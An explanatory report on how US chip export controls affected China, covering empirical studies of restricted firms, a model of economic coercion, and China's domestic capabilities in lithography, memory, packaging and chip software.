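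Open trade would not necessarily have kept China dependent on foreign suppliers. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* compares chips with electric vehicles, an industry in which China rose without foreign export controls to push it. Tesla greatly expanded the Chinese supply chain for electric vehicles and made it more sophisticated, and that chain now also supplies Tesla's competitors. The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that most of Tesla's early Chinese employees had moved to Chinese rivals. The case undermines the assumption, common among critics of the chip controls, that China would have kept buying from abroad without them. CSIS does not claim, however, that export controls would have prevented China's rise in electric vehicles.

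China's policy of building its own supply chain already existed, and the controls most likely added customers. A subsidy can pay for a factory, but it does not make a cloud company buy its chips, and before the controls Chinese companies had good reasons to buy better foreign ones. Even under the controls, Huawei preferred foreign manufacturing. In 2024 it got around them by buying roughly $500 million worth of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC through another company, according to Epoch AI. If SMIC's most patriotic customer went to such lengths to use TSMC, voluntary demand for SMIC's best process was probably weak.

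The controls may also have changed where China directs its effort. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* reports that overall chip investment in China dipped slightly in early 2025, while spending on semiconductor equipment rose by more than 53%. American Affairs describes Huawei as the centre of an ecosystem of about two thousand semiconductor companies, with about thirty organisations working on advanced lithography. China would have much less reason to develop its own advanced lithography if ASML could sell it EUV machines. But equipment spending can also rise for other reasons, such as factories stockpiling because they expect tighter controls.

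A widely shared version of the case against controls relies on weaker evidence. Hale (2026), in *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*, relays a *South China Morning Post* story about research by the bank Morgan Stanley. The underlying data cover 229 companies that listed on the STAR Market, Shanghai's exchange for technology companies, between 2022 and 2026. A company has to be fairly successful to list, so the sample leaves out those that tried to replace foreign technology and failed. It also has no comparison group, and many of the 229 might have listed without the controls because the government had been funding the industry since 2014.

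### What happened to the restricted companies

Better evidence comes from economists who use a method called difference-in-differences to compare companies affected by a restriction with similar companies that were not. If the two groups followed similar trends before the restriction and diverged afterward, the restriction is a plausible cause.

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examines how supply chains changed when BIS put Chinese companies on the Entity List or one of two similar lists. It follows companies from three years before a listing to three years after. Listed companies lost American suppliers and formed more new relationships with Chinese ones. Their total number of suppliers did not change significantly, so Chinese suppliers seem to have replaced the American ones.

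Companies outside China and the United States that already supplied the listed companies also gained revenue, especially those based in countries allied with the United States. Crosignani and colleagues give the example of ASML, which sold more machines to Chinese companies for years before the Dutch government restricted the sales. Replacing American suppliers with other foreign ones does not build a Chinese supply chain. It may even have delayed one, until Japan and the Netherlands cut off much of that alternative with their own controls.

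American suppliers also withdrew further than the law required. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same work, matched 92 listed Chinese companies to 357 American suppliers. After one of their customers was listed, these suppliers ended 50% to 75% more relationships with unlisted Chinese companies and started 60% to 68% fewer new relationships in China. They may have feared that an unlisted customer would pass goods on to a listed one. Unlisted Chinese companies therefore also have a reason to hedge, since they could lose an American supplier when another company is listed.

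A new Chinese supplier may be worse than the American one it replaces, which a count of supplier relationships doesn't capture. Studies of research and patents better measure whether China is learning to make the restricted goods. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a 2007 American rule that restricted exports to China of certain goods with both civilian and military uses. BIS had planned to cover 77 product categories but dropped 18 of them after a review. The paper compares Chinese companies that had imported products from any of the 59 restricted categories with companies that had imported products only from the 18 dropped categories.

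Imports of the restricted products from the United States fell by 89.5% relative to their earlier average. Total imports of these products fell by 55.4%, so other foreign suppliers did not fill the gap. The affected companies then raised their research spending by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. Patent applications in related technologies rose even more, by 361%, among the Chinese companies that had been supplying them with such products. These suppliers did not file significantly more patents in other areas, which suggests that they were responding to the loss of American supply.

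The 2007 rule is about as close to an experiment as export controls get, but BIS did not choose the 18 dropped products at random. It considered their military usefulness, how much the United States exported and whether other countries sold them. The Chinese government may have been more eager to support militarily useful products regardless of the rule. A patent application also does not show that a working product exists, let alone one that a factory can make cheaply in large numbers.

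Other work suggests that restrictions reduce innovation at the companies they target. *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), examined the patents of about 28,000 Chinese companies, 182 of which were on the Entity List or affiliated with a listed organisation. Listing reduced both the number of a company's patents and their quality, measured by how often later patents cited them. The whole decline came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. A company that loses a research partner loses some of the knowledge it would need to replace what it can no longer buy from suppliers.

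Listed companies also shrink. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), researchers at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, estimate in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* that listing reduced revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and total assets by 36%. It had no significant effect on solvency, so listed companies were not generally heading for bankruptcy. The estimates are based on the 149 of 1,227 listed companies that had enough financial data. The researchers also could not see whether owners had moved business into new companies that were not on the list. If some did, part of the revenue that listed companies lost went to those new companies.

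Researchers have not settled whether listing makes a company innovate more or less. Cao and colleagues found a decline, but Albertson and colleagues cite four recent papers that found more research or patenting after listing. The studies use different samples and comparison groups.

The findings are more consistent for the companies that supply the restricted ones. Liu and colleagues found the largest rise in related patents among suppliers, and Crosignani and colleagues found that listed companies turned to new Chinese suppliers. Cao and colleagues, despite their findings about listed companies, found that patents rose modestly in the fields that supply technology to the restricted fields and fell in the fields that use technology from them. This fits the buyer's comparison, since companies that can replace a lost foreign supplier gain customers, while those further down the chain have to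 work with worse inputs. The results are fairly good evidence that restrictions strengthen the incentive to build a domestic supply chain, even if Huawei or SMIC would have been better off without the restrictions.

None of these studies isolates the effect of the October 2022 controls, and the same method would have trouble doing so. It compares restricted companies with similar unrestricted ones, but a countrywide control changes the prospects of every advanced chip company in China at once. The studies of individual listings also have this problem to some extent. If unlisted companies saw what happened to Huawei and started looking for Chinese suppliers themselves, the difference between listed and unlisted companies would understate the total effect. It is therefore largely guesswork how much sooner, if at all, China will have its own advanced chips because of the controls.

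### The response to the November 2026 rule

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 made it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign foundries and packaging companies. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* reported their first reactions a week later. Biren, a Shanghai designer of AI chips, said it had already replaced the affected components and services with Chinese or in-house ones. Iluvatar CoreX cited its partnerships with Chinese suppliers. Enflame said it had plenty of orders and was developing AI chips for cloud computing with a domestic supply chain.

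Companies have a strong incentive to reassure investors when their share prices are falling, and investors were not convinced at first. Shares in Biren, Iluvatar CoreX and MetaX, which all design chips and pay other companies to make them, fell to their lowest levels since listing. An industry analyst told Yicai that even designers with enough orders may have to reconsider when they can get manufacturing capacity, and how much. If they all turn to SMIC, they will compete with Huawei for the same production lines.

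Within days, investors were buying into a different group of companies. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* reported on 1 December that shares in Huawei's suppliers and in Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment, packaging and memory had surged, some by the daily limit of 20%. Share prices only reflect investors' expectations, but these followed the pattern in the patent studies, with the designers losing and the companies that could replace their foreign suppliers gaining.

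The part of the rule that restricts renting chips abroad may also affect demand. Yicai cites a report by the brokerage Orient Securities that leading Chinese developers of language models have indicated they will adopt chips from Huawei and Alibaba faster. Orient Securities calls this a turning point, from using Chinese chips out of necessity to actively pursuing them. That interpretation doesn't fit the timing well, because the developers changed their plans just after Washington restricted the alternative. Orient Securities also acknowledges that training advanced models on Chinese chips remains a major challenge.

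### Why using leverage leads others to insure against it

Export controls on chips are one way a powerful country can use other countries' dependence on it. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models this mathematically, with one powerful country, called the hegemon, and many others. The hegemon supplies an input that the others can also make at home, though less well. In the paper's main example, the input is financial services, such as a system for international payments.

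The hegemon's input improves as more countries use it, as a payment system does. The home-made alternatives each serve one country and never reach the same scale. This makes a single global system efficient, and it also makes leaving that system expensive. The hegemon's power over a country is the difference between two outcomes:

power = value with the hegemon's input − value without it

The hegemon can threaten to withdraw the input unless the country pays, changes its trade policy or makes a political concession. The country will agree to any demand that harms it less than losing access would.

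Governments in the model anticipate this and act first, either by subsidising a domestic alternative or by restricting use of the hegemon's input. Both policies sacrifice some of the gains from trade, but a government has little reason to protect gains that the hegemon would then demand in concessions. Its country's share depends on how well it could manage alone. In the simplest version of the model, every country therefore finds it best to decouple completely.

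The result is worse for everyone than if no country had used coercion. Each country that leaves makes the shared system less useful for those that remain, and no government takes this harm to the others into account. The hegemon also loses, because it has no power over countries that no longer use its input. It can do better by credibly promising to limit its threats, for instance by submitting to the rules of an international organisation. Other countries then have less reason to protect themselves by leaving, so they stay in the system and the hegemon keeps more of its power.

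Clayton and colleagues also find that power rises steeply as the hegemon's share of an input approaches 100%. A standard formula for models of this kind shows why. If a country loses access to suppliers that made up a share *s* of its spending on an input, its cost of getting the same result from the remaining suppliers is multiplied by:

(1 − s)^(−1/(e − 1))

Here *e* measures how easily one supplier's product can replace another's. With *e* set at 3 for illustration, a country that loses suppliers that held 95% of its market sees its costs rise to about 4.5 times their earlier level. At 85%, costs rise to about 2.6 times, and at 50% to about 1.4 times. Growing the home industry from 5% of the market to 15% therefore removes more than half of the extra cost of being cut off, so a country can insure itself against much of that cost without replacing all its imports.

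This describes AI chips only in part. The economies of scale certainly exist. Nvidia's software improves with use, as the hegemon's payment system does, and every Chinese developer that moves to Huawei shifts some of that benefit to Huawei. The point about small shares applies less well, because the formula assumes that the remaining suppliers can expand at the same price. Huawei cannot expand quickly while high-bandwidth memory is scarce, so a 15% share of the chip market would protect China less than the formula implies. No Chinese-made EUV machine is on the market, so China cannot yet buy even a small share of its machines from a domestic supplier.

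A larger difference is that the hegemon in the model wants trade to continue and threatens to stop it to get something else. Since 2022 the United States has mostly carried out the threat, in order to slow China down. A country that has already lost access to a product doesn't have to guess whether it will be cut off, and has no reason to make concessions to preserve that access. China's incentive to build an alternative should therefore be stronger than in the model, and the United States should have less leverage later.

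The model's remedy, a promise of restraint, would also be hard to apply because it helps only if China believes it. American policy has changed direction several times in two years, most recently by easing some chip sales to China and then restricting rentals abroad. Given this record, a Chinese company would not see its risk of being cut off as low, whatever the current rules allow.

### Satellites and rare earths

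Customers have previously turned away from dominant suppliers that restricted exports. In 1999 the United States began to treat commercial satellites as munitions under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Anyone exporting a satellite with a controlled American part then needed American permission, even if the satellite was European. The European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space responded by selling satellites that it advertised as "ITAR-free". China bought some and, beginning in 2007, launched them on its own rockets, which the American rules would otherwise have prevented.

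American manufacturers blamed the rules for their falling share of the world market, and in 2014 the United States moved most commercial satellites back to BIS's less strict system. Thales Alenia had given up its ITAR-free satellite the year before, after American officials concluded that some of its parts had been under ITAR control all along. Removing every American part from a complicated machine was difficult even for an experienced company that could draw on all of Europe's space industry.

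In the satellite case, Chinese customers had a capable supplier in a U.S.-allied country that had not joined the American restrictions. For chips, the Japanese and Dutch controls and the foreign direct product rule leave China with fewer foreign suppliers to turn to. But China was mostly a customer for such satellites, and Thales Alenia had only a commercial interest in replacing the American parts. The Chinese government, by contrast, treats chips as a matter of national security and will pay for attempts that no company would make for profit.

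In the case of rare earths, China was the country restricting exports. Rare earths are a group of metals used in magnets, catalysts and electronics. China mined about 97% of the world's supply in 2010, and it cut its export quotas by about 40% that year, during a dispute with Japan over the Senkaku Islands. Liu and colleagues summarise a 2025 study by Alfaro and colleagues as finding that the cuts encouraged alternative supply and prompted innovation around the world in industries that use rare earths heavily. Albertson and colleagues add that these industries increased their exports from countries other than China. The restriction thus strengthened some foreign competitors of the Chinese manufacturers that still had unrestricted access to rare earths.

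This is probably the best historical evidence that restricting an input leads others to need it less, but the customers had advantages that China lacks today. Manufacturers in many rich countries faced the same shortage and could all use whatever any of them invented. They could also redesign products to need less of the metal, and mining companies already knew how to extract it elsewhere. China has to replace several of the world's most difficult manufacturing steps largely on its own, and nobody knows how to design an AI chip that can be made without an advanced factory. Even with the customers' advantages, the rest of the world still depends on China for rare earths, as the Chinese mineral controls since 2023 show.

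## Which steps of chipmaking can China carry out without foreign suppliers?

Chinese companies can now carry out some version of almost every step in making an AI chip, but they still depend on some foreign equipment and components. SMIC makes 7-nanometre-class chips in China but prints them with Dutch machines, and Huawei's best AI chip of 2025 contained South Korean memory. In a February 2026 journal article that TrendForce reported on, Chinese industry leaders named three areas in which the United States has tried to contain them: chip design software, silicon wafers and manufacturing equipment, particularly EUV lithography.

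### Printing fine circuits without EUV

A lithography machine can print parallel lines only down to a certain pitch, the distance from one line to the next. For a single exposure the limit is roughly:

smallest pitch = 0.5 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, hold a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. They use light of 193 nanometres and have a numerical aperture of 1.35, so their limit is about 71 nanometres. ASML's standard EUV machines use light of 13.5 nanometres and have a numerical aperture of 0.33, so their limit is about 20 nanometres.

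SMIC's most advanced process in mass production, N+3, has metal lines 32.5 nanometres apart. The research firm SemiAnalysis measured this spacing by taking apart Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor, and Huxiu's *SemiAnalysis公开麒麟9030拆解报告* (2026) summarises the results. Doubling the lines that an immersion machine prints would only bring them to about 36 nanometres apart, so SMIC has to quadruple them.

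The technique is self-aligned quadruple patterning, for which Huawei has also filed patents, according to Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026). SMIC also uses it for the fins, the thin ridges of silicon that form the transistors. The machine prints lines 128 nanometres apart. The factory coats them with a thin film, etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of the lines, and removes the original lines. This leaves twice as many lines, narrower and 64 nanometres apart. Repeating these steps leaves lines 32 nanometres apart, and the factory uses further exposures to cut away the parts the circuit doesn't need.

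Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend processor takes about eight months from the start of the wafer to the finished package, compared with about three months for similar nodes at TSMC. Patterning may not explain the whole difference. The longer production time also slows improvement, because engineers wait longer to find out whether a change made the finished chips better.

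Extra steps also reduce yield. For example, if a process had 100 additional steps and each ruined 0.2% of the dies, only 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 82%, would survive them. SemiAnalysis's electron-microscope images also show subtler damage in N+3, where the trenches for the finest metal lines have sloping walls and material piled up at the bottom.

SMIC may be able to go beyond 7 nanometres with DUV. Its next process, N+4, could in theory reach about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, matching TSMC's 5-nanometre process. This upgrade would be much harder than the last one because more layers would need quadruple patterning. N+5 could reach about 164 million if SMIC also learned to thin the wafer and connect transistors from the back.

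### Chinese DUV machines

SMIC makes its advanced chips with machines from ASML. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes China's 7-nanometre chips to DUV machines that Chinese companies stockpiled before the restrictions, rather than to a domestic breakthrough. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. It can still buy one immersion model, the NXT:1980Di. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) describes machines of that series as perfectly capable of making 7-nanometre-class logic.

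Chinese replacements for foreign DUV lithography machines have recently moved from prototypes to small-scale production. The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* first reported this in July 2026. A day later, Potkin's Reuters report, *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*, identified the manufacturer as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company that has taken in teams from two older lithography firms, SMEE and Yuliangsheng. The plan was to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027.

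In September the *Financial Times* reported a higher target of 12 machines from Yuliangsheng by the end of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026). Yuliangsheng and Aishengna share an address, so the two figures probably count overlapping work and shouldn't be added together. Both figures are small. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, compares the five machines a year with ASML's 130.

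Nobody outside the project knows exactly how good China's immersion lithography machines are. Techzine's *Huawei leads China’s development of an ASML alternative* reports that SMIC is using multiple patterning on a 28-nanometre model to make 7-nanometre-level chips, while TrendForce reports that the current tests use less complex chips. Tom's Hardware's *China's largest foundry testing first domestic immersion DUV lithography tool* compared an earlier version with the NXT:1950i, which ASML first shipped in 2009. Potkin's source said the new machine needs more testing and remains far from matching ASML's. A factory needs every layer to line up with the one below it over thousands of wafers, and tests on a handful of machines can't establish whether they are that reliable.

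The machines are also only partly Chinese. According to the *Financial Times*, Yuliangsheng's machine uses projection lenses from the German company Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Industry sources suggested that the lenses could have come from China's second-hand market. If so, Yuliangsheng can build only as many machines as it can find second-hand lenses for. Gigaphoton of Japan and ASML's subsidiary Cymer dominate the market for light sources, but the Chinese firm RSLaser has reportedly supplied one for SMEE's 28-nanometre machine, which SMEE says is in the last stage of customer validation.

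Huawei has invested in RSLaser and a Chinese maker of precision optics, and it helps get the finished machines into factories. An analyst quoted in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls this "a project management role", and it may matter as much as the money. In 2023 a Chinese semiconductor executive told the *Financial Times* that no chipmaker had ever dared to run a domestic lithography machine in its factory. ASML improved its machines by working closely with TSMC for years. A Chinese toolmaker can't do the same until a chipmaker gives up production time to an inferior machine, and Huawei can test domestic machines on its own lines.

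### The EUV prototype

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography is much harder. The machine fires lasers at drops of molten tin 50,000 times a second to make a plasma that emits EUV light, then focuses the light with mirrors that take months to produce.

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reports that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, completed a prototype EUV lithography machine in early 2025. Some of the engineers worked under false names. The prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor and generates EUV light, but it had not made a working chip when Reuters published its report. Its main weakness is the optics, because the team struggled to get systems like those Zeiss makes for ASML. The machine contains parts salvaged from older ASML machines and, according to two of Reuters' sources, export-restricted components from Nikon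 and Canon.

A Chinese start-up has demonstrated an EUV light source with 90% domestic components, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. The source produced 15 watts, but commercial machines need several hundred because weaker light requires a longer exposure for each wafer.

The government wants working chips from the Shenzhen prototype by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects commercial production much later. It judges that China's best DUV machine in 2025 was about as advanced as ASML's were in 2007. After that, ASML took eight years to ship a machine capable of 7 nanometres, and TSMC took three more to begin mass production. Adding those 8 to 11 years to 2025 gives 2033 to 2036 for China's DUV machines. The same method gives 2037 to 2039 for EUV.

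These dates conflict less than they seem to, because a working chip can come years before commercial production. ASML needed 18 years to get from its first EUV prototype, in 2001, to chips on the market. Still, ASML is a single case, and China has some advantages that ASML lacked. Its engineers know which approaches worked (ASML tried xenon before settling on tin), the state will pay for work with no commercial prospects, and former ASML employees bring knowledge that isn't in patents. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines by 2030. The best reason to expect slower progress is that ASML could rely on suppliers that were already the best in the world at optics and lasers, and one lagging component is enough to hold up the whole machine.

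### What SMIC can make

N+3 fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. That is slightly more than TSMC's N6, a refinement of the 7-nanometre process TSMC introduced in 2018. Nvidia's Rubin chips are made with TSMC's N3P, which fits 224 million, about twice as many as N+3.

The teardown found that N+3's metal lines are closer together than those of Intel's new 18A process, which are 36 nanometres apart. But Intel moved the power wiring to the back of the wafer, which allowed it to use wider spacing that is easier to manufacture. James (2026) reports in *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* that N+3 is 38% behind 18A in transistor density.

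Power consumption may be the larger problem. One of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more integer work than the Kirin 9030's largest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5, so it does more than five times the work per watt. Apple's designs account for some of the difference, but Huxiu attributes much of it to the Kirin's manufacturing process, which needs a high voltage to reach high speeds. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, also found that density had improved but a significant efficiency gap remained.

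As for capacity, Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei is building factories of its own, and Huxiu says Hua Hong, another Chinese foundry, now has licences for SMIC's N+2 and N+3 processes. How many of those wafers become AI chips depends on yield. If defects fall at random across a wafer, the share of dies without any is:

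yield = e^(−D × A)

Here *D* is the number of defects per square centimetre and *A* is the area of the die. Epoch AI's example of a 137-square-millimetre phone processor with a yield of 70% implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At the same rate, the dies in Huawei's last two AI chips would do far worse:

Ascend 910C, 665 mm²: e^(−0.26 × 6.65) ≈ 18%

Ascend 950, 400 mm²: e^(−0.26 × 4.00) ≈ 35%

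Each chip contains two of these dies. Counting the failures, one working pair for the 910C takes up about 7,500 square millimetres of wafer, while a pair for the 950 takes up about 2,300. A standard 300-millimetre wafer would therefore supply about nine 910Cs or 30 of the 950s. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei shrank its dies when it had to rely more on SMIC. (In practice designers can rescue some faulty dies by switching off the damaged parts, so actual yields may be better.)

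Chinese toolmakers have done well in etching, deposition and cleaning, but SMIC depends on foreign suppliers for materials as well as lithography machines. Photoresist is the light-sensitive coating that records the pattern on the wafer, and AI Futures Project puts the domestic share below 1% for the main types used with DUV. Even with a Chinese lithography machine, SMIC would still be exposed to Japanese export controls if it used Japanese photoresist.

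### Memory

To make high-bandwidth memory, a manufacturer grinds DRAM dies thin, runs copper connections vertically through them and stacks them. Taller stacks are harder to make. If each layer is attached successfully 98% of the time, 85% of eight-layer stacks will work, but only 78% of twelve-layer ones.

CXMT is the main Chinese supplier, and a smaller company, XMC, is beginning production. Patel and colleagues put CXMT's ordinary memory only a couple of years behind the leaders, and SemiAnalysis found CXMT chips in one version of the phone it took apart. Epoch AI puts Chinese suppliers two generations behind in HBM and expects that CXMT is mass-producing stacks of eight layers, not twelve.

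CXMT has money to spend on catching up. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) reports that its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about seven times that of a year earlier, partly because a worldwide shortage has raised memory prices. Those prices also give it a reason to keep making ordinary memory. CXMT still depends on foreign equipment. Patel and colleagues say that it stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 and could still buy leading machines from Japan for the vertical connections.

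Because HBM is scarce, Huawei has designed a version of its Ascend 950 chip that uses slower memory. This version, the 950PR, has 128 gigabytes with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second, half that of the older 910C. The 950DT has the same logic dies but up to 144 gigabytes of memory at 4 terabytes a second. Huawei describes the 950PR's memory as its own form of HBM, which it developed with CXMT. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the cheaper memory found in phones. In a purported photograph of the chip, the memory modules are too far from the logic dies to be HBM.

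The slower memory matters more when a language model writes an answer than when it processes the prompt. The model first processes the whole prompt at once, a stage known as prefill. The chip uses each weight it reads from memory for many words of the prompt, so arithmetic speed is the main limit. In the next stage, decode, the model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the weights again for each token. If the weights fill 100 gigabytes, the 950PR could read them 16 times a second and the 950DT 40 times, so a single user would get at most that many tokens a second. Huawei sells the 950PR for prefill and saves its HBM for the 950DT.

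Demand for the 950PR suggests that Patel and colleagues were too pessimistic in 2025, when they dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models and for serving them on a large scale. By May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, the 950PR was the main AI chip that China's largest technology companies were trying to buy, and its price had risen by about 20%. However, these companies had few alternatives, and a chip that is good at prefill still needs others for decode.

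### Packaging and stacked logic

Packaging is probably China's strongest manufacturing step, thanks to JCET, Tongfu and Huatian, which do ordinary packaging for foreign chip companies. The advanced packaging that AI chips need is scarcer. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* (2026) describes access to CoWoS-type packaging, advanced logic and HBM as severely constrained.

Huawei's plans rely heavily on packaging. The company projects that the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, will have four times the performance of the 950. Epoch AI expects a move to N+4 to add only 20% to transistor density. Most of the remaining 3.3-fold gain would have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. A bigger package has more places to fail, and each failure wastes more good silicon and scarce memory.

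In the longer run, Huawei wants to stack logic dies. Its LogicFolding technique splits a block of logic between two dies and bonds them face to face. Signals that would otherwise cross a die along horizontal wires can take a short vertical path, which saves time and power. This requires hybrid bonding, which fuses copper pads on one die directly to pads on the other, because the solder bumps in ordinary HBM stacks are too large and too far apart. The Chinese memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding in its storage chips, but those run cooler and tolerate more defects than logic chips do.

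The first chip with LogicFolding, the Kirin 9050 Pro, reached phones in 2026. Huawei reports that folding raised density by 54% and, depending on the settings, either cut power by 41% or raised the peak clock speed by 13%. The density figure is comparable only with Huawei's own figures, since the company claims 155 million transistors per square millimetre for its 2025 chip, while SemiAnalysis measured 113 million. A teardown found that the lower die is mostly cache and input-output circuits (Downing, 2026, *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*). Bùi, in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, likens the design to AMD's processors with stacked cache and calls the results impressive. Huawei has therefore managed the bonding in a commercial product but has done less of the harder task of dividing the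 computing logic itself.

Huawei's stacked AI chips are due much later than its phone chips, with the Ascend 990 in 2030. By 2031 Huawei wants to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by stacking 5-nanometre-class dies. Heat is a bigger problem for AI chips, because an Ascend draws hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone chip, and the heat from two layers has to leave through the same area. Yield is also lower for larger dies. If a factory bonds whole wafers together, both dies in a pair have to work. Epoch AI's figures imply that this happens for 49% of phone-sized pairs (0.7 × 0.7) but only about 1% of pairs of 800 square millimetres (0.12 × 0.12). Testing the dies first and bonding only good ones would avoid most of this loss but slow the process. Nvidia will reportedly stack dies on TSMC's 1.6-nanometre process in 2028.

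LogicFolding also depends on foreign machines, although China can still buy them. EV Group of Austria makes the tools that bond whole wafers, and Besi of the Netherlands is the leading maker of tools that bond individual dies. US controls cover neither type. Besi made about 27% of its sales in China in the first half of 2025, and 45% in the fourth quarter. Naura unveiled a Chinese bonder in March 2026, but for now part of China's strength in packaging depends on tools that other governments have chosen not to restrict.

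### Software for designing and running chips

Design software lays out billions of transistors and checks that the chip will work and that a factory can make it. Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Germany's Siemens sell most of it. Chinese alternatives exist, the best known from Empyrean, but the leading Chinese designers have long used foreign tools. China has skilled engineers, and SemiAnalysis credits N+3's density largely to their careful work on fitting the circuit design and the manufacturing process to each other. Stacked logic will require more capable software, which Epoch AI lists among the improvements Huawei needs to reach its 2031 target.

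A finished AI chip also needs software that turns a developer's model into instructions for the hardware. Nvidia's is called CUDA, and Huawei's, first released in 2018, is called CANN. Software quality greatly affects how fast a chip runs models. On one Nvidia system, SemiAnalysis measured 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one program for running models and almost five times as many, 9,228, with another.

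Huawei's CANN software needs no foreign machine or material, so nobody can cut off its supply. It lags Nvidia's CUDA, but Huawei is trying to make switching from CUDA easier. It has published many of CANN's components, connected its chips to PyTorch and other common tools, and given the Ascend 950 hardware support for CUDA's style of programming.

The best evidence of progress comes from DeepSeek. After failing to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, the company optimised its V4 model, released in April 2026, for Ascend and CANN. Huawei's engineers reportedly worked with DeepSeek before the launch, and all of Huawei's Ascend systems could run V4 on the day of its release. Running a model is easier than training one, however, and Tom's Hardware noted in May that Chinese companies still faced constraints in training large models on domestic chips.

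### Stockpiled dies, memory and machines

Market figures usually classify an AI chip by the company that designed it. By that measure, Huawei's leading AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, was Chinese, but a teardown found that it contained logic dies from TSMC and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from Samsung and SK Hynix.

The rise in Huawei's Ascend shipments from 2024 to 2025 is poor evidence that Chinese factories were making more of the chips, because Huawei also had a stockpile of dies made by TSMC. Patel and colleagues estimate that it obtained more than 2.9 million of these dies. They put its shipments at 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly the single-die 910B, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs with two dies each. Those shipments required about two million dies. SMIC made some of them, but on paper the TSMC stockpile could have covered them all.

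Memory followed the same pattern. Chinese companies acquired about 13 million foreign HBM stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung shipped seven million of them in roughly the month between the announcement of the US controls in December 2024 and their enforcement. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. It breaks down its estimate of 1.5 million Ascend chips for that year by the source of their memory:

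- 750,000 use the slower, non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT.
- 430,000 use stockpiled or previously smuggled foreign HBM.
- 240,000 use Chinese HBM.
- 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM.

About a third of Huawei's AI chips in 2026 would then contain foreign memory, and only about a sixth would contain Chinese HBM. The smuggling figures are speculative because Epoch AI infers them from unexplained jumps in two distributors' revenue.

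Other parts of the system that appear Chinese may come from foreign suppliers. Patel and colleagues believe that TSMC made both the network switches for Huawei's large clusters and the main processors for its servers on orders from shell companies. In July 2026 the Chinese company Sugon switched on what it calls a fully domestic cluster of 100,000 AI chips. Zhang describes the chips as Chinese-designed, which does not establish who made them or their memory.

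An ASML scanner that SMIC bought in 2023 can keep printing chips for many years if someone maintains it. Foreign machines like this give China a steadier supply than a stockpile of dies, which runs out as the dies are used, but China still depends on spare parts and repairs. Potkin notes that Chinese DUV machines would give chipmakers an alternative if Western governments restricted servicing as well as sales.

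| Step | What Chinese companies can do | Distance from the frontier | Remaining foreign input |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV lithography | Make a few immersion machines a year, still in testing | About where ASML was in 2007–2009 | ASML's installed machines and their upkeep; Zeiss lenses; some light sources |
| EUV lithography | Generate EUV light in a prototype | No working chips reported; ASML's customers have sold EUV-made chips since 2019 | Optics; salvaged ASML parts; Nikon and Canon components |
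| Other tools and materials | Supply many etching, deposition and cleaning tools | Varies; very weak in photoresist | Photoresist; silicon wafers; some American and Japanese tools |
| Logic manufacturing | Mass-produce 7-nanometre-class chips at SMIC | Half the density of TSMC's N3P, with low yields | Almost all lithography machines |
| High-bandwidth memory | Make early volumes at CXMT and XMC | About two generations | Stockpiled and smuggled stacks; Japanese tools |
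| Packaging | Package ordinary chips at great scale; bond two layers in a phone chip | Close in ordinary packaging, behind in large AI packages | Austrian and Dutch bonding machines, still on sale |
| Design software | Offer partial alternatives | Behind, by an uncertain amount | American and German programs |
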